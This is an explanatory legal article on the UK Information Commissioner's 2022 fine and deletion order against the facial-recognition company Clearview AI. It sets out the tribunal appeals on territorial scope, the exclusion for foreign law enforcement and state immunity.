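# The UK Information Commissioner's case against Clearview AI: the 2022 fine and the appeals

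## The joint investigation and the May 2022 fine and deletion order

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs of faces from the public internet and sells searches of them to police forces and security agencies. In May 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined Clearview £7,552,800 and ordered it to delete the data it held about UK residents. Clearview had no office in the UK and by then had no customers there, and it appealed, arguing that the Commissioner had no power over it. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Commissioner's notices, agreed with Clearview in October 2023. The Upper Tribunal, which corrects that tribunal's errors of law, reversed the ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's further appeal in October 2026 and had given no judgment by 6 December 2026. No tribunal has yet decided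 whether Clearview broke data protection law or whether the fine was the right size.

"The Commissioner" refers to a person and, in ordinary use, also to the office that supports that person, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Elizabeth Denham was Commissioner when the investigation opened in 2020, and John Edwards held the post at the time of the fine.

### Clearview and its UK trial

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz incorporated Clearview in 2017, and it took its present name in 2019, according to the First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023). It is a Delaware company with its main place of business in New York and its servers in Virginia. Its software copies photographs from websites, discards those without a face, and converts each remaining face into a list of numbers, called a facial vector, so that similar faces get similar numbers.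 A client uploads a photograph, called the probe image, and receives the faces that most resemble it, with links to the pages they came from. By October 2022 the database held an estimated 20 billion images or more and was growing by perhaps 75 million a day. Clearview once had commercial clients, but by the time of the fine it served only government agencies and their contractors, in the United States and other countries, such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico.

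Between June 2019 and March 2020, Clearview let a small number of UK clients try the service, and they ran 721 searches, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025). The ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022), which imposed the fine, reports that at least five law enforcement bodies took part, apparently without paying. Some of them searched for the same person more than once, and some found matches, according to the notice. The users included the Metropolitan Police, the Ministry of Defence and the National Crime Agency, according to TechSpot's *UK privacy watchdog fines Clearview £7.5 million and orders database purge*.

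The UK police trial mattered mainly as evidence that Clearview's database held many images of UK residents. Clearview had told the Commissioner in July 2020 that it could not say how many it held, so the Commissioner had to rely on inference. The Commissioner argued that UK police would have had no reason to test a database without UK faces, and some of their searches had succeeded. The First-tier Tribunal later gave this argument little weight because nobody had told the judges why the trial ended, and one possible reason was that the database held too few UK faces to be useful.

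The Commissioner had a second, better argument that the database contained UK residents' faces. Clearview took no steps to exclude UK residents from its more than 10 billion images, and about 96% of households in Great Britain had internet access. The tribunal accepted a similar inference but declined to estimate the number of UK faces.

### Personal data, controllers and companies abroad

The EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied in the UK until 11pm on 31 December 2020, when the nearly identical UK GDPR replaced it. Clearview's activity took place before and after that date, so the Commissioner relied on both laws ("the GDPRs").

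Personal data are any information about an identifiable living person, including publicly posted photographs. "Processing" covers almost anything a company does with such data, including copying and storing them. Biometric data are measurements of the body, such as a facial vector, that can identify a person. When a company uses them for that purpose, the GDPRs class them as special category data, and Article 9 bans processing them unless a listed exception applies.

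Most duties fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how personal data are processed. The Commissioner split Clearview's work into two activities. Activity 1 was building and maintaining the database. The Commissioner treated Clearview as the sole controller for this activity because it acted on its own initiative and took no instructions from clients. Activity 2 was running a client's search and returning the results. The Commissioner treated Clearview and the client as controllers together for this activity, because Clearview designed the service and chose what kinds of client could use it, while the client chose to run the search.

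The GDPRs apply to Clearview, a New York company, only if it falls within the territorial scope set out in Article 3. That article covers companies with an establishment in the UK. It also covers a foreign company if it offers goods or services to people in the UK or if, under Article 3(2)(b), its processing is "related to" the monitoring of those people's behaviour, so far as the behaviour takes place in the UK. The Commissioner relied only on Article 3(2)(b).

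The Commissioner argued in the penalty notice that Clearview's clients were monitoring people's behaviour. A police officer who uploads a probe image wants to know who someone is and what that person has been doing, and the results may show the person in several places over time. The Commissioner regarded looking for such information as monitoring. With so many UK residents in the database, he reasoned, some of the people monitored must be in the UK, and some of the behaviour must have happened there. He considered Clearview's own processing "related to" this monitoring because the database exists for that purpose and the clients could not do the monitoring without it. In his view, this was so even though the clients were now all abroad.

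Clearview responded that any monitoring was done by its clients, and that Article 3(2)(b) applies only to a company that does the monitoring itself. It also argued that a rule that extends to other countries should be read narrowly. The Commissioner replied that the database was very closely linked to the clients' work, and that a narrow reading would let a company scrape the whole world's photographs and escape UK and EU regulators by setting up somewhere with weaker rules.

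The argument about consequences is a strong reason to want such a power, but weaker evidence that Parliament and the EU's legislators had granted it. Linklaters' *UK*, a law firm's commentary on the notices, suggests that the Commissioner resorted to this argument because the reading of "monitoring" was unconventional. In the announcement by the ICO (2022), Edwards said that Clearview itself "effectively monitors their behaviour", whereas the notice attributed the monitoring to the clients.

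### The investigation with Australia

On 9 July 2020 the ICO and its Australian counterpart, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), announced a joint investigation into Clearview's use of scraped data and biometrics. The case did not begin with a complaint from the public. The OAIC had already made preliminary enquiries (OAIC, 2020). The two offices worked under a memorandum of understanding and a wider cooperation arrangement among privacy regulators.

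The two regulators shared only the gathering of evidence. Each applied its own country's law, reached its own outcome, and separately examined its own police forces' use of the tool, the OAIC (2021) explained when the joint work ended. The Australian police inquiry found against the federal police, who had tried Clearview without first completing a privacy impact assessment, according to the OAIC's *AFP ordered to strengthen privacy governance*.

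Australia finished first, with Angelene Falk, the Australian Information Commissioner, making a formal determination on 14 October 2021 and publishing it on 3 November. Falk found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means, and had not taken reasonable steps to notify people or to make sure that the information it disclosed was accurate. According to the OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians’ privacy* (2021), Falk ordered Clearview to stop collecting faces from individuals in Australia and to destroy the images and templates it already had.

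Clearview had also argued in Australia that, as a US company, it was outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Falk rejected the argument because Clearview carried on business in Australia, pointing to its repeated, automated collection of images of Australians' faces for profit. Her decision is of limited help to the UK Commissioner because the Australian test doesn't require a company to monitor behaviour.

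Clearview challenged the determination before Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which found that the company had breached some of the country's privacy principles. Clearview withdrew its appeal in August 2023, before the tribunal decided what it had to do about the breaches. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind confirmed in the OAIC's *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024) that the original orders therefore still stand. She also decided to put no further resources into pursuing the company for the time being, despite press reports that it was still collecting images of Australians' faces.

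In 2021 Privacy International, a London charity that campaigns against surveillance, complained about Clearview to the ICO and other European regulators. On 29 November the ICO announced that it provisionally intended to fine Clearview just over £17 million, and issued a provisional order to stop processing UK data and delete them. Privacy International presented this as a result of its submissions in *Victory! The ICO provisionally issues £17 million fine against facial recognition company* (2021). The submissions may well have helped, but the investigation was by then more than a year old, and the First-tier Tribunal later noted that complaints had not prompted the investigation.

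The announcement came as Denham's term was ending. In a statement reproduced in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO may fine Clearview AI Inc over £17 million*, she said that Clearview "were and may be continuing to process significant volumes of UK people's information". A provisional notice gives the company a chance to respond before the regulator decides, and Clearview used its response mostly to argue about jurisdiction.

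### What Clearview had allegedly done wrong

The ICO's two final notices are dated 18 May 2022, and it announced them five days later. The monetary penalty notice is the fine, and the enforcement notice is the order to stop and delete. The Commissioner alleged infringements of ten articles, or parts of them, in each of the GDPRs, based on four kinds of conduct.

The most serious breach was that Clearview collected photographs of people's faces without telling them and without a legal ground. Article 5(1)(a) requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent. The ICO called the processing unfair because nobody who posts a photograph would expect it to end up in a worldwide database for the police to search. Many people had not posted the photograph themselves, and those who later made a picture private had no indication that Clearview would remove it. Article 6 lists the grounds for processing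 personal data, such as consent, and Article 9 adds stricter conditions for biometric data. A controller has to show that it meets these requirements, and Clearview had not tried to. Clearview also had not given people the information that Article 14 requires when a company gets their data from somewhere else. They could find out about the processing only if they came across Clearview's website or a news report.

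Article 5(1)(e) allows a company to keep data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs them. Clearview also had no retention policy, and the Commissioner saw no sign of when, or whether, it removed images.

The Commissioner also complained that Clearview, whether or not it had refused any particular request, got in the way of people's rights to see their data (Article 15), correct it (16), have it erased (17), object to its use (21) and be protected from certain automated decisions (22). People who did not know about the database could not ask about it. Those who did had to send Clearview another photograph of themselves to find out whether they were in it, which would put many people off. Clearview had once let UK residents ask for their images to be left out of searches, but it had since stopped.

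Finally, Clearview had never carried out a data protection impact assessment, the written study of risks that Article 35 demands before high-risk processing.

Clearview did not contest any of this in its response to the provisional notice. The Commissioner took the silence as an admission that a defence would be "hopeless" if the GDPRs applied, which reads too much into it. Linklaters found the silence odd, because the database's purpose of catching criminals might have given Clearview a legal ground, a justification for using biometric data and an exemption from some of the rights. Clearview denied the breaches when it appealed. The notices therefore give only the Commissioner's case on these points, and no tribunal has tested it.

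### How the Commissioner arrived at £7,552,800

The maximum fine for breaches of this kind under the UK GDPR is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Clearview refused to disclose its turnover. In setting the fine, the Commissioner followed the ICO's five-step policy, and only one step resulted in a figure.

Step 1 removes any financial gain from the breach. The Commissioner had no accounts to work from, so set this amount at zero. Step 2 adds an amount to censure the breach, based on its scale and severity. The Commissioner chose €9 million, "just below the mid-point" of the available range. The remaining steps allow additions for aggravating factors and deterrence, and a reduction for mitigating factors, including financial hardship, but none of them changed the figure. At the exchange rate of 25 April 2022, €9 million came to £7,552,800. The Commissioner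 appears to have worked in euros, since the figure is round in that currency, in which the fixed maximum is €20 million and the mid-point €10 million.

The starting point therefore determined the fine. In setting it, the Commissioner weighed factors for and against a higher penalty. The processing had gone on since 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and the people affected could not see it. The data were biometric, and some may have been about children. The Commissioner also noted that Clearview had offered its service to Ukraine for identifying Russian soldiers and the dead, which showed how its uses could spread. In Clearview's favour, the Commissioner thought the breach negligent rather than deliberate, because the company seemed to believe sincerely that the GDPRs did not apply to it. Clearview had also left the UK market and had answered the ICO's enquiries on time, though not always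 fully.

The final fine was less than half the provisional figure of just over £17 million, which was close to the fixed maximum. The reason for the cut is unclear. The ICO stated only that the Commissioner had reconsidered the amount after receiving Clearview's representations. Simmons & Simmons' *UK Information Commissioner’s Office (ICO) fines Clearview AI £7.5m* (2022) attributes the cut to some of those representations, without saying which, and adds that the fine was still the third largest the ICO had imposed. Linklaters thought the sum surprisingly low and noted that the Commissioner had given no reason for the discount.

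The penalty notice contains one clue in its reply to Clearview, which had called an earlier estimate of its turnover capricious. The Commissioner answered that the objection no longer mattered because the final calculation did not use turnover. The estimate seems to have played some part in the provisional figure and then been dropped. The Commissioner had also changed, as Ropes & Gray's *Facial recognition* (2022) points out, and Edwards seems to have cared more about deletion than about money. In a Politico interview that Linklaters cites, he said he had offered to waive the fine if Clearview would delete the data and stay out of the UK, but Clearview declined.

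The Commissioner gave the company until 17 June 2022 to pay, but would not enforce the penalty while an appeal was pending.

### The order to stop and delete

The enforcement notice asked for more than the fine did, since it went to the contents of the database. It had four parts, as summarised in Willkie's *UK Information Commissioner’s Office imposes £7.5 million fine on Clearview AI* (2022):

- Clearview had to delete the personal data of UK residents from its database.
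- It had to stop processing such data, which included scraping any more of them from the internet.
- It could not offer the database to customers in the UK.
- If it ever wanted to resume any of this, it first had to carry out an impact assessment and send the results to the ICO.

For the deletion, TechSpot reported a deadline of six months, unless Clearview won an appeal.

Clearview said that it could not tell which of its billions of faces belonged to UK residents, which would make the deletion order difficult to carry out. The First-tier Tribunal later agreed that nothing in Clearview's technology could determine where a person lives. The location of a photograph does not settle this, because the person in it may have been visiting.

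The Commissioner replied by pointing to Illinois, which has a biometric privacy law that lets individuals sue. Clearview had given undertakings there to settle litigation. It had blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in Illinois, and had set up a "geofence" to discard new images from the state. It had also agreed not to compute facial vectors from images whose metadata pointed to Illinois, or which came from servers with Illinois IP addresses or from web pages with words such as "Chicago" in their URLs. According to Linklaters and a note by Birketts, *AI technologies more than a slap in the face*, comparable steps for the UK would be enough for "practical compliance". Both firms trace the undertakings to Mutnick v Clearview AI. The tribunal connected them with Clearview's settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union on 4 May 2022, two weeks before the date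 on the notices.

The reply refutes the claim that Clearview could do nothing, but it also shows that the available methods were limited. Websites usually strip out location data when someone uploads a photograph. In January 2022, Clearview estimated from a search of 3 billion images that only 2% still had any. Filters on server and web addresses would catch more, but they would miss a picture of someone in Leeds on an American social network if its address contained no reference to the UK. Blocking a photograph from searches also falls short of deleting it. The order seemed to require Clearview to remove every UK resident, but in practice it would have removed only those who were easy to find.

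The First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview did not even filter out photographs whose location data showed that they came from the UK, and had never checked how many there were. The tribunal also found that Clearview could not detect where a website's server was, which is hard to reconcile with the Illinois undertaking about server addresses.

Clearview publicly said that any fine was "incorrect as a matter of law" because it did no business in the UK and was not subject to the ICO's jurisdiction, as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *ICO imposes £7.5m monetary penalty on facial recognition database company*. On 29 June 2022 Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, disputing both the breaches and the Commissioner's power to issue the notices.

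## The October 2023 ruling that the Commissioner had no power to act

The First-tier Tribunal dealt with jurisdiction first, because if the Commissioner had no power over Clearview, the notices would fall and the tribunal would not need to decide whether the company had broken the law. Judge Lynn Griffin and two other members heard the arguments from 21 to 23 November 2022 and gave their decision on 17 October 2023. Clearview won on the argument to which it had given less attention. The tribunal held that Clearview was within the GDPRs' territorial scope, but that an exclusion for activities outside EU law applied because the company's clients did law enforcement and national security work for foreign states.

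The Commissioner called nobody to give oral evidence, so the tribunal based its account of the service on documents and the testimony of Thomas Mulcaire, Clearview's general counsel, who had no qualifications in IT.

### How a photograph becomes a search result

If someone posts a photograph of a friend at a football match on a public web page, Clearview may copy it using a scraper, a program that visits websites and copies the images on them. Clearview's own general scraper skips sites that carry a standard instruction for search engines to keep out. Contractors also supply images, using scrapers that each target a single site and ignore such instructions. Neither kind of scraper can reach images protected by a password.

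The scraper copies the photograph and some of the information around it, such as the page's address, any caption and, on social media, the name and description on the profile. It also copies the camera's record of the date and place, if the website has not removed it. The software discards photographs without a face. For the rest, an algorithm computes a facial vector, a set of numbers that work like coordinates, and stores the vectors of similar faces near one another. The parties called this clustering "indexing". The system does not index other things in the picture, such as a football scarf, or group people by family or ethnicity. The photograph, the vector and the accompanying information go into separate databases, linked by a shared identifier.

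Months later, a detective abroad uploads a picture of the friend as a probe image. The software computes a vector from it, compares this with the stored vectors and returns up to 120 photographs in order of similarity. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle marks a weaker one. If no face is similar enough, the detective gets no results. The system does not determine whether two photographs show the same person, and Clearview tells clients in its code of conduct to verify any identification by other means. Each result links to the original page, where the detective can read more. Clients can also set an alert for when the scrapers collect another matching face.

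The collection of 20 billion images would double in roughly nine months at the rate the tribunal recorded, about 75 million a day.

The tribunal sorted these steps into the Commissioner's two activities. Activity 1 covers everything from scraping to clustering, and Activity 2 begins when the detective uploads the probe image and includes any later alerts. The tribunal also agreed with the Commissioner about who the controllers were, which nobody had disputed for Activity 1.

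### Who was monitoring behaviour

Most of the tribunal's reasoning on Article 3(2)(b) concerned whether Clearview's processing was "related to" the monitoring of people's behaviour in the UK.

The GDPRs define neither "behaviour" nor "monitoring". The tribunal reasoned that behaviour must mean more than being alive, since every photograph of a living person shows that much. As a rough test, it said that a description of someone's behaviour will include a verb. Where people are, what they are doing, whom they associate with and what they are carrying or wearing all count as behaviour, but a name, an age or a hair colour does not. The test is loose, as the tribunal admitted, because most facts about a person can be worded as either behaviour or a characteristic. For example, the tribunal counted being a parent as an aspect of behaviour, although it looks more like a characteristic.

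The search results in evidence showed plenty of behaviour, however the term is defined. The Commissioner's counsel questioned Mulcaire about the material Clearview held on one man. According to the Upper Tribunal, the images showed him smoking, drinking, performing music, holding a large quantity of dollar bills and carrying a handgun. He appeared over time with the same child, and in more than one police mugshot.

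The tribunal interpreted "monitoring" using Recital 24, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's articles. The test there is whether people "are tracked on the internet", and the recital mentions the possible later use of techniques for profiling them. The tribunal noted that the word was "tracked" rather than "tracking", and concluded that a single search could be enough, for example if it showed where someone had been on a particular day. This reasoning relies heavily on the form of the verb, since "are tracked" can equally describe something continuous. The tribunal's other examples were stronger. A client might search for the same face repeatedly, or piece together an account of someone's life from photographs taken at different times.

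Clearview argued that its service was valuable mainly for identifying people quickly, and that any information about their behaviour was incidental. The tribunal agreed that identifying someone would not by itself amount to monitoring. But it concluded that Clearview's clients were monitoring behaviour, because investigators also want to know what a suspect has done and where to find them next, and would use whatever the results contained. In one example, the service had helped the authorities detain a wanted person who had posted details of their travel arrangements.

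The tribunal found that Clearview itself was not monitoring people's behaviour. The Commissioner had argued, as a fallback that did not clearly appear in the notices, that gathering and clustering faces from around the world was comparable to state surveillance. The tribunal answered that the software used nothing about a person's behaviour to compute or arrange the vectors, and that this mathematical exercise revealed nothing about what anyone had done. This is true of the vectors, but Clearview also stored the photographs and accompanying text, which revealed a good deal. The Upper Tribunal later disagreed with the finding.

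The monitoring also had to concern behaviour in the UK, and the tribunal relied on inference to find that it did. It accepted that the database contained photographs of people in the UK and that every search would compare the probe image with their vectors. It thought these people were less likely to appear in the results, because foreign police mostly investigate crime at home, but some investigations cross borders. It therefore found UK monitoring "more likely than not", though it cited no search by a foreign client that had returned someone in the UK.

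### The clients' monitoring and *Soriano v Forensic News*

The tribunal rejected Clearview's main argument, that Article 3(2)(b) applies only to a company that does the monitoring itself. One reason was that the article refers to "the monitoring" rather than "their monitoring", which suggested that it did not matter who was responsible for it. The tribunal also worried that a company could otherwise escape the GDPRs by handing the monitoring to someone else.

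The tribunal held that both activities were connected closely enough to the clients' monitoring to be "related to" it. It found that the clients could not do this monitoring without the database that Clearview built in Activity 1, and that the purpose of Activity 2 was to make the monitoring possible. Clearview had no other reason for collecting and organising the data.

The only authority directly on Article 3 was *Soriano v Forensic News*, which the Court of Appeal decided in December 2021. According to 5RB's *Landmark GDPR appeal allowed in Soriano v Forensic News LLC & ors*, it was the first appellate decision on the GDPR's territorial reach. Walter Soriano wanted to sue an American news organisation and its journalists in England over what they had published about him. Lord Justice Warby saw a "compelling case" that they had monitored his behaviour by assembling and analysing information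 about it, and that publishing the results was processing related to that monitoring. But Soriano needed only a real prospect of success to serve his claim abroad, so the court did not settle the point. According to the law firm Wiggin, Warby suggested inviting the Information Commissioner to consider intervening when the issues came up for a definitive ruling.

Dechert's *Tribunal Overturns UK ICO's Enforcement Action Against Clearview AI* (2023) describes the tribunal as following *Soriano*'s expansive approach. That is a fair description of how the tribunal read the words "related to", but the tribunal was wrong to cite *Soriano* as a case in which one controller processed data and a different one did the monitoring. Mayer Brown's summary (2022) shows that the website operator and its employees did both. The order of events also differed, since the journalists monitored first and published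 afterwards, whereas Clearview gathers and matches photographs before its clients learn anything from them. *Soriano* therefore supports a broad reading of "related to", but it does not directly support applying Article 3(2)(b) to one company because of what another does. For that, the tribunal had to rely on the Article's wording and on its own concern about outsourcing.

The Commissioner had won on territorial scope. If the tribunal had ruled only on that issue, the case would have gone on to a hearing about the alleged breaches.

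### The exclusion for activities outside EU law

The kind of activity involved may put a company's processing outside the GDPRs, even if the company is within their territorial scope. Article 2(2)(a) of the EU GDPR excludes processing in the course of an activity that "falls outside the scope of Union law". Recital 16 gives national security as an example.

The UK GDPR has a similar effect for foreign companies. Article 2(1)(a) covers processing in the course of activities that fell outside EU law immediately before the new regime began, but Article 3(2A) excludes that processing for companies abroad. They are covered only for "relevant processing", which means processing within the UK GDPR except "processing described in Article 2(1)(a)" and two further categories. A company in the UK may therefore have duties under the UK GDPR for processing that would not be covered if a foreign company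 did it. The tribunal saw the question for Clearview as the same under both laws, namely whether its processing was in the course of an activity outside the scope of EU law.

The EU GDPR and UK GDPR have a separate exclusion for police forces and other "competent authorities", which have their own data protection rules. Nobody asked the tribunal to decide whether Clearview or its clients fell under that exclusion.

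Both sides accepted that the GDPRs do not govern what foreign governments do, because one state cannot seek to control another. The tribunal treated the rest as mainly a question of fact, and the evidence came from Mulcaire, who testified that every client carried out criminal law enforcement or national security functions and used the service for them. Clearview had decided in May 2020 to deactivate any remaining users without a connection to such government work, and its terms of service prohibited commercial use. The Commissioner did not challenge this evidence.

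The Commissioner pointed out that some clients were contractors and suggested that these were private companies. The tribunal was satisfied that the contractors themselves carried out law enforcement or national security functions, and saw too little evidence to suggest otherwise. It also refused to consider whether Clearview might take on commercial clients again. Only the company's own policy prevented this, but the tribunal saw no present intention to do it and judged the Commissioner's power by the service Clearview offered when he issued the notices.

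The tribunal found that Clearview had no commercial clients during the period the notices covered. But the penalty notice dated the processing from May 2018, and the tribunal itself said that commercial clients were using the service before 2020. An exclusion that depends on foreign law enforcement would not obviously cover searches run for those clients.

The tribunal concluded from the evidence about Clearview's clients that the company's processing was in the course of an activity outside the scope of EU law. Article 2(2)(a) excluded the processing before the end of 2020, and Article 3(2A) excluded the processing since then. The Commissioner therefore had no power to issue either notice.

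### From the clients' activity to Clearview's own

This conclusion is the weakest part of the ruling. Even if a foreign police force is beyond the Commissioner's reach, it does not follow that a private company is too because it sells something to that force. The tribunal wrote that it had reached its conclusion "for all these reasons", but those reasons were about Clearview's clients. The Upper Tribunal later called the conclusion a non sequitur.

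The words "in the course of" might supply the missing step. When a detective uploads a probe image during an investigation, Clearview's search arguably takes place in the course of that investigation. This argument works best for Activity 2 and is much weaker for Activity 1, because Clearview scrapes and stores the photograph from the football match when probably no police force anywhere is interested in the person in it, and perhaps none ever will be. The tribunal separated the two activities when it considered monitoring, but it did not ask whether the exclusion applied equally to both.

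Alternatively, the tribunal may have regarded Clearview as performing a state function itself, or as being in the same legal position as its clients. Nobody had argued this, and Clearview's counsel later accepted before the Upper Tribunal that such a view would have been an error of law. Similarly, a private contractor may help with police work without exercising the authority of a state, and Mulcaire's general evidence about "functions" does not show whether the contractors were exercising it.

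The thin reasoning may be partly due to how the parties presented the case. The First-tier Tribunal recorded that Clearview concentrated on Article 3 and raised the exclusion as a second argument. On appeal, Clearview's counsel conceded that its case on jurisdiction had rested on territorial scope. The tribunal rejected the Article 3 argument and decided the case on the exclusion, which had received much less attention.

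### How people read the ruling

Clearview lost on territorial scope and won on material scope, but at least one early report blurred the two. On the day of the ruling, Hersey and Clark (2023), in *Clearview AI overturns UK privacy enforcement*, reported that the regulator had no jurisdiction over "the US-based company". They wrote that the processing was beyond the UK GDPR despite that law's extraterritorial powers, and separately that it was beyond "the overall GDPR" because law enforcement used the service. This wording makes the clients' police work look like an additional ground and suggests that Clearview also won on territorial scope. The confusion is understandable because the UK GDPR places the relevant exclusion in Article 3, under the heading "Territorial scope". But the exclusion depends on the kind of activity, so a New York company that sold the same searches to shops or employers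 could not have relied on this reasoning.

Lawyers' summaries were not always accurate either. Reed Smith's *Clearview AI Inc successfully appeals £7.5 million fine from the ICO* states that Clearview's own processing constituted monitoring, which the tribunal had expressly rejected. IAPP's *UK First-tier Tribunal overturns ICO enforcement action against Clearview AI* correctly reports that the clients did the monitoring and that Clearview's processing was related to it. Allnutt and Hunt (2023), in *Clearview successfully overturns £7.5 million ICO fine*, write that Clearview's use of the data was "for law enforcement purposes". This attributes the clients' purpose to Clearview, and so omits the step that the tribunal had failed to explain.

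The ICO stressed that its defeat was narrow. Privacy Laws & Business' *Clearview wins its appeal against the ICO at the First Tier Tribunal* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the judgment covered "a specific exemption around foreign law enforcement" and left the office able to act against other foreign companies that scrape UK residents' data. Pinsent Masons' *UK GDPR still has extra-territorial scope despite Clearview AI ruling, firms warned* gave businesses similar advice.

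On 17 November 2023 the Commissioner announced that he was seeking permission to appeal. The ICO's *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal Clearview AI Inc ruling* (2023) welcomed the finding on territorial scope as giving businesses "certainty". This was optimistic, because First-tier Tribunal decisions do not bind later ones. The Commissioner had a stronger argument in disputing that Clearview itself processed data for foreign law enforcement. Edwards said he wanted to clarify whether companies that profit from images of UK people could claim to be "engaged in 'law enforcement'".

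Mulcaire called the appeal "meritless" in a statement to Biometric Update (*UK ICO seeks to appeal data privacy decision on Clearview AI*, 2023) and said the tribunal had vindicated Clearview's "common-sense position" that it was outside the ICO's jurisdiction. The tribunal had reached that conclusion, but it had rejected Clearview's main argument for it.

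## The October 2025 ruling that restored the Commissioner's power

On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal held that the Commissioner had the power to fine Clearview and order it to delete data. In the tribunal's view, the exclusion that won Clearview its 2023 appeal concerns only EU member states and does not protect a private company that sells to foreign police. The tribunal also went further than the First-tier Tribunal on territorial scope, finding that Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour.

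### The grounds of appeal

On 20 January 2025, the Commissioner got permission to appeal on four grounds. He argued that the First-tier Tribunal was wrong to place the clients' monitoring outside EU law and that, even if it was right about the clients, it was wrong to place Clearview's own processing outside EU law. He also argued that Clearview itself monitored behaviour, and that the tribunal should have considered whether the UK police trial of 2019 and 2020 gave him power over the company.

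Clearview defended the ruling and added four reasons why it was outside the GDPRs' territorial scope:

- Article 3(2)(b) applies only to a company that does the monitoring itself.
- Monitoring by a client that is outside the GDPRs does not count.
- Clearview's processing was not closely enough connected to its clients' monitoring to be "related to" it.
- The First-tier Tribunal had no adequate evidence that clients had monitored anyone's behaviour in the UK.

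The Commissioner objected that Clearview's arguments amounted to a cross-appeal, for which the company had missed the deadline. Judge Church, one of the three judges on the panel, admitted them anyway because of the public interest in a ruling on Article 3. That put at risk the part of the 2023 decision that the Commissioner had won. The decision to admit the arguments also helped Privacy International, which applied in April to intervene on the Commissioner's side. Church allowed the charity 25 pages of written argument and half an hour at the hearing, partly because of its expertise in territorial scope.

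The panel heard the case from 9 to 11 June 2025. According to *Fine for Clearview AI was right, Privacy International tells UK appeal trial* (Figueiredo, 2025), a report from the hearing, Privacy International wanted the same result as the Commissioner but relied on a different legal theory. Privacy International had also filed decisions against Clearview by regulators in Greece, Austria and the Netherlands. The judges did not rely on these decisions because their role was to correct errors of law and they would not take new evidence.

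The Commissioner won on every ground except the one about the UK trial. The penalty notice had relied on the trial, and the Commissioner's counsel had questioned Mulcaire about it. But the Commissioner had left it out of his arguments on jurisdiction, including a 77-page response to Clearview's original appeal. The Upper Tribunal held that the First-tier Tribunal made no error of law by overlooking a point that nobody had pressed. The trial might have given the Commissioner a simpler argument, since British police were much more likely than foreign forces to be looking for people in the UK.

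### Three readings of the exclusion

Everyone still agreed that the Commissioner could not regulate foreign governments, but they disagreed about where that limit comes from and whether it protects a private supplier. The dispute was about Article 2(2)(a) of the EU GDPR, which excludes activities outside the scope of EU law. The tribunal treated the UK GDPR's equivalent as having the same meaning.

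The Commissioner read the exclusion as covering everything the EU has no power to regulate. This included the activities of foreign states because of comity, the tribunal's collective term for the principles that keep one state from controlling the acts of another. Privacy International thought the exclusion concerned only the division of powers within the EU, and so covered matters that member states had kept for themselves, such as national security and foreign policy. In its view, the exclusion did not need to mention foreign states because international law already put them beyond the GDPR.

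Clearview's counsel, Anya Proops KC, argued that both readings made the exclusion redundant, since the EU already had no power over foreign states or over its members' national security. Legislators do not enact pointless provisions, she said, so the exclusion must protect somebody else, and she proposed companies whose processing takes place "in the course of" a state's work. Otherwise, she argued, a regulator could control a foreign police force by the "back door", through its suppliers. In her account, when a detective uploads a probe image, the detective's processing and Clearview's are "effectively merged". Clearview had not put this argument to the First-tier Tribunal.

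The Upper Tribunal adopted Privacy International's reading. The EU's Court of Justice had held several times that courts must interpret the exclusion strictly. In *Schrems II*, it held that the GDPR covered Facebook's transfers of data from Ireland to the United States, even though American security agencies might later process the data. In a Latvian case about the publication of drivers' penalty points, it limited the exclusion to what state authorities do to safeguard national security, and to activities of the same kind.

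The tribunal acknowledged that none of these cases decided whether the exclusion also covers a foreign state's own activities. It reasoned that an exclusion is either narrow or it is not. That was hasty, because a court can read a provision strictly in one dispute without settling what it means in another. The GDPR's wording better supported the narrow reading. Recital 16, which explains the exclusion, mentions national security and the member states' common foreign policy, but not other countries. Proops and Privacy International's counsel had both compared EU legislation to the rules of a members' club, and the judges thought it would be strange for such rules to deal with non-members. They accepted that the exclusion then had only the modest purpose of reassuring member states, but considered that purpose legitimate.

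The choice between the Commissioner's reading and Privacy International's did not affect the result, because under either one Clearview could win only if comity protected it. The tribunal had stronger reasons for rejecting Clearview's own reading, and that rejection mattered much more.

The tribunal found that the argument about pointless provisions counted against Clearview. If international law already stopped the EU from regulating companies like Clearview, the exclusion would be just as pointless on Clearview's reading. If international law did not stop it, Clearview's reading would mean that the legislators had chosen to protect such companies more than they had to, and the tribunal found nothing in the GDPR to suggest they had made that choice.

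The tribunal also rejected the claim that the two parties' processing merged. Proops focused on the moment when Clearview and its client exchange data, and accepted that Clearview's earlier scraping and arranging of the photographs did not merge with anything. During the exchange, the detective uploads an image and Clearview then runs a search, and neither takes part in the other's task. The judges saw no more merging here than in any other two-way exchange of electronic data.

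Proops also made the more practical argument that regulating Clearview would change a tool that foreign police use. The deletion order would have this effect, since a detective in Brazil would find fewer UK faces once Clearview complied. But to overturn the notices, Clearview needed a legal rule that forbade this kind of indirect effect.

### Why state immunity did not protect Clearview

State immunity prevents the courts of one country from judging the sovereign acts of another. Under the State Immunity Act 1978, a body separate from the state, such as a private company, can share the immunity only for things it does "in the exercise of sovereign authority". The immunity also protects a state's servants and agents, because a claimant could otherwise get round the immunity by suing them. Clearview cited *Koo Golden East Mongolia v Bank of Nova Scotia*, a dispute about gold in which the Court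 of Appeal protected a Canadian bank because it was the agent of Mongolia's central bank.

Clearview did not claim to be anyone's agent. Its counsel, Proops, accepted that it carried out no state activities itself and did not act in its clients' place. Clearview needed this independence for its separate argument that it neither controlled nor knew what clients did with their search results. The Upper Tribunal therefore found no basis for immunity. No one had cited an authority that protects a company selling its services to a state independently and on commercial terms.

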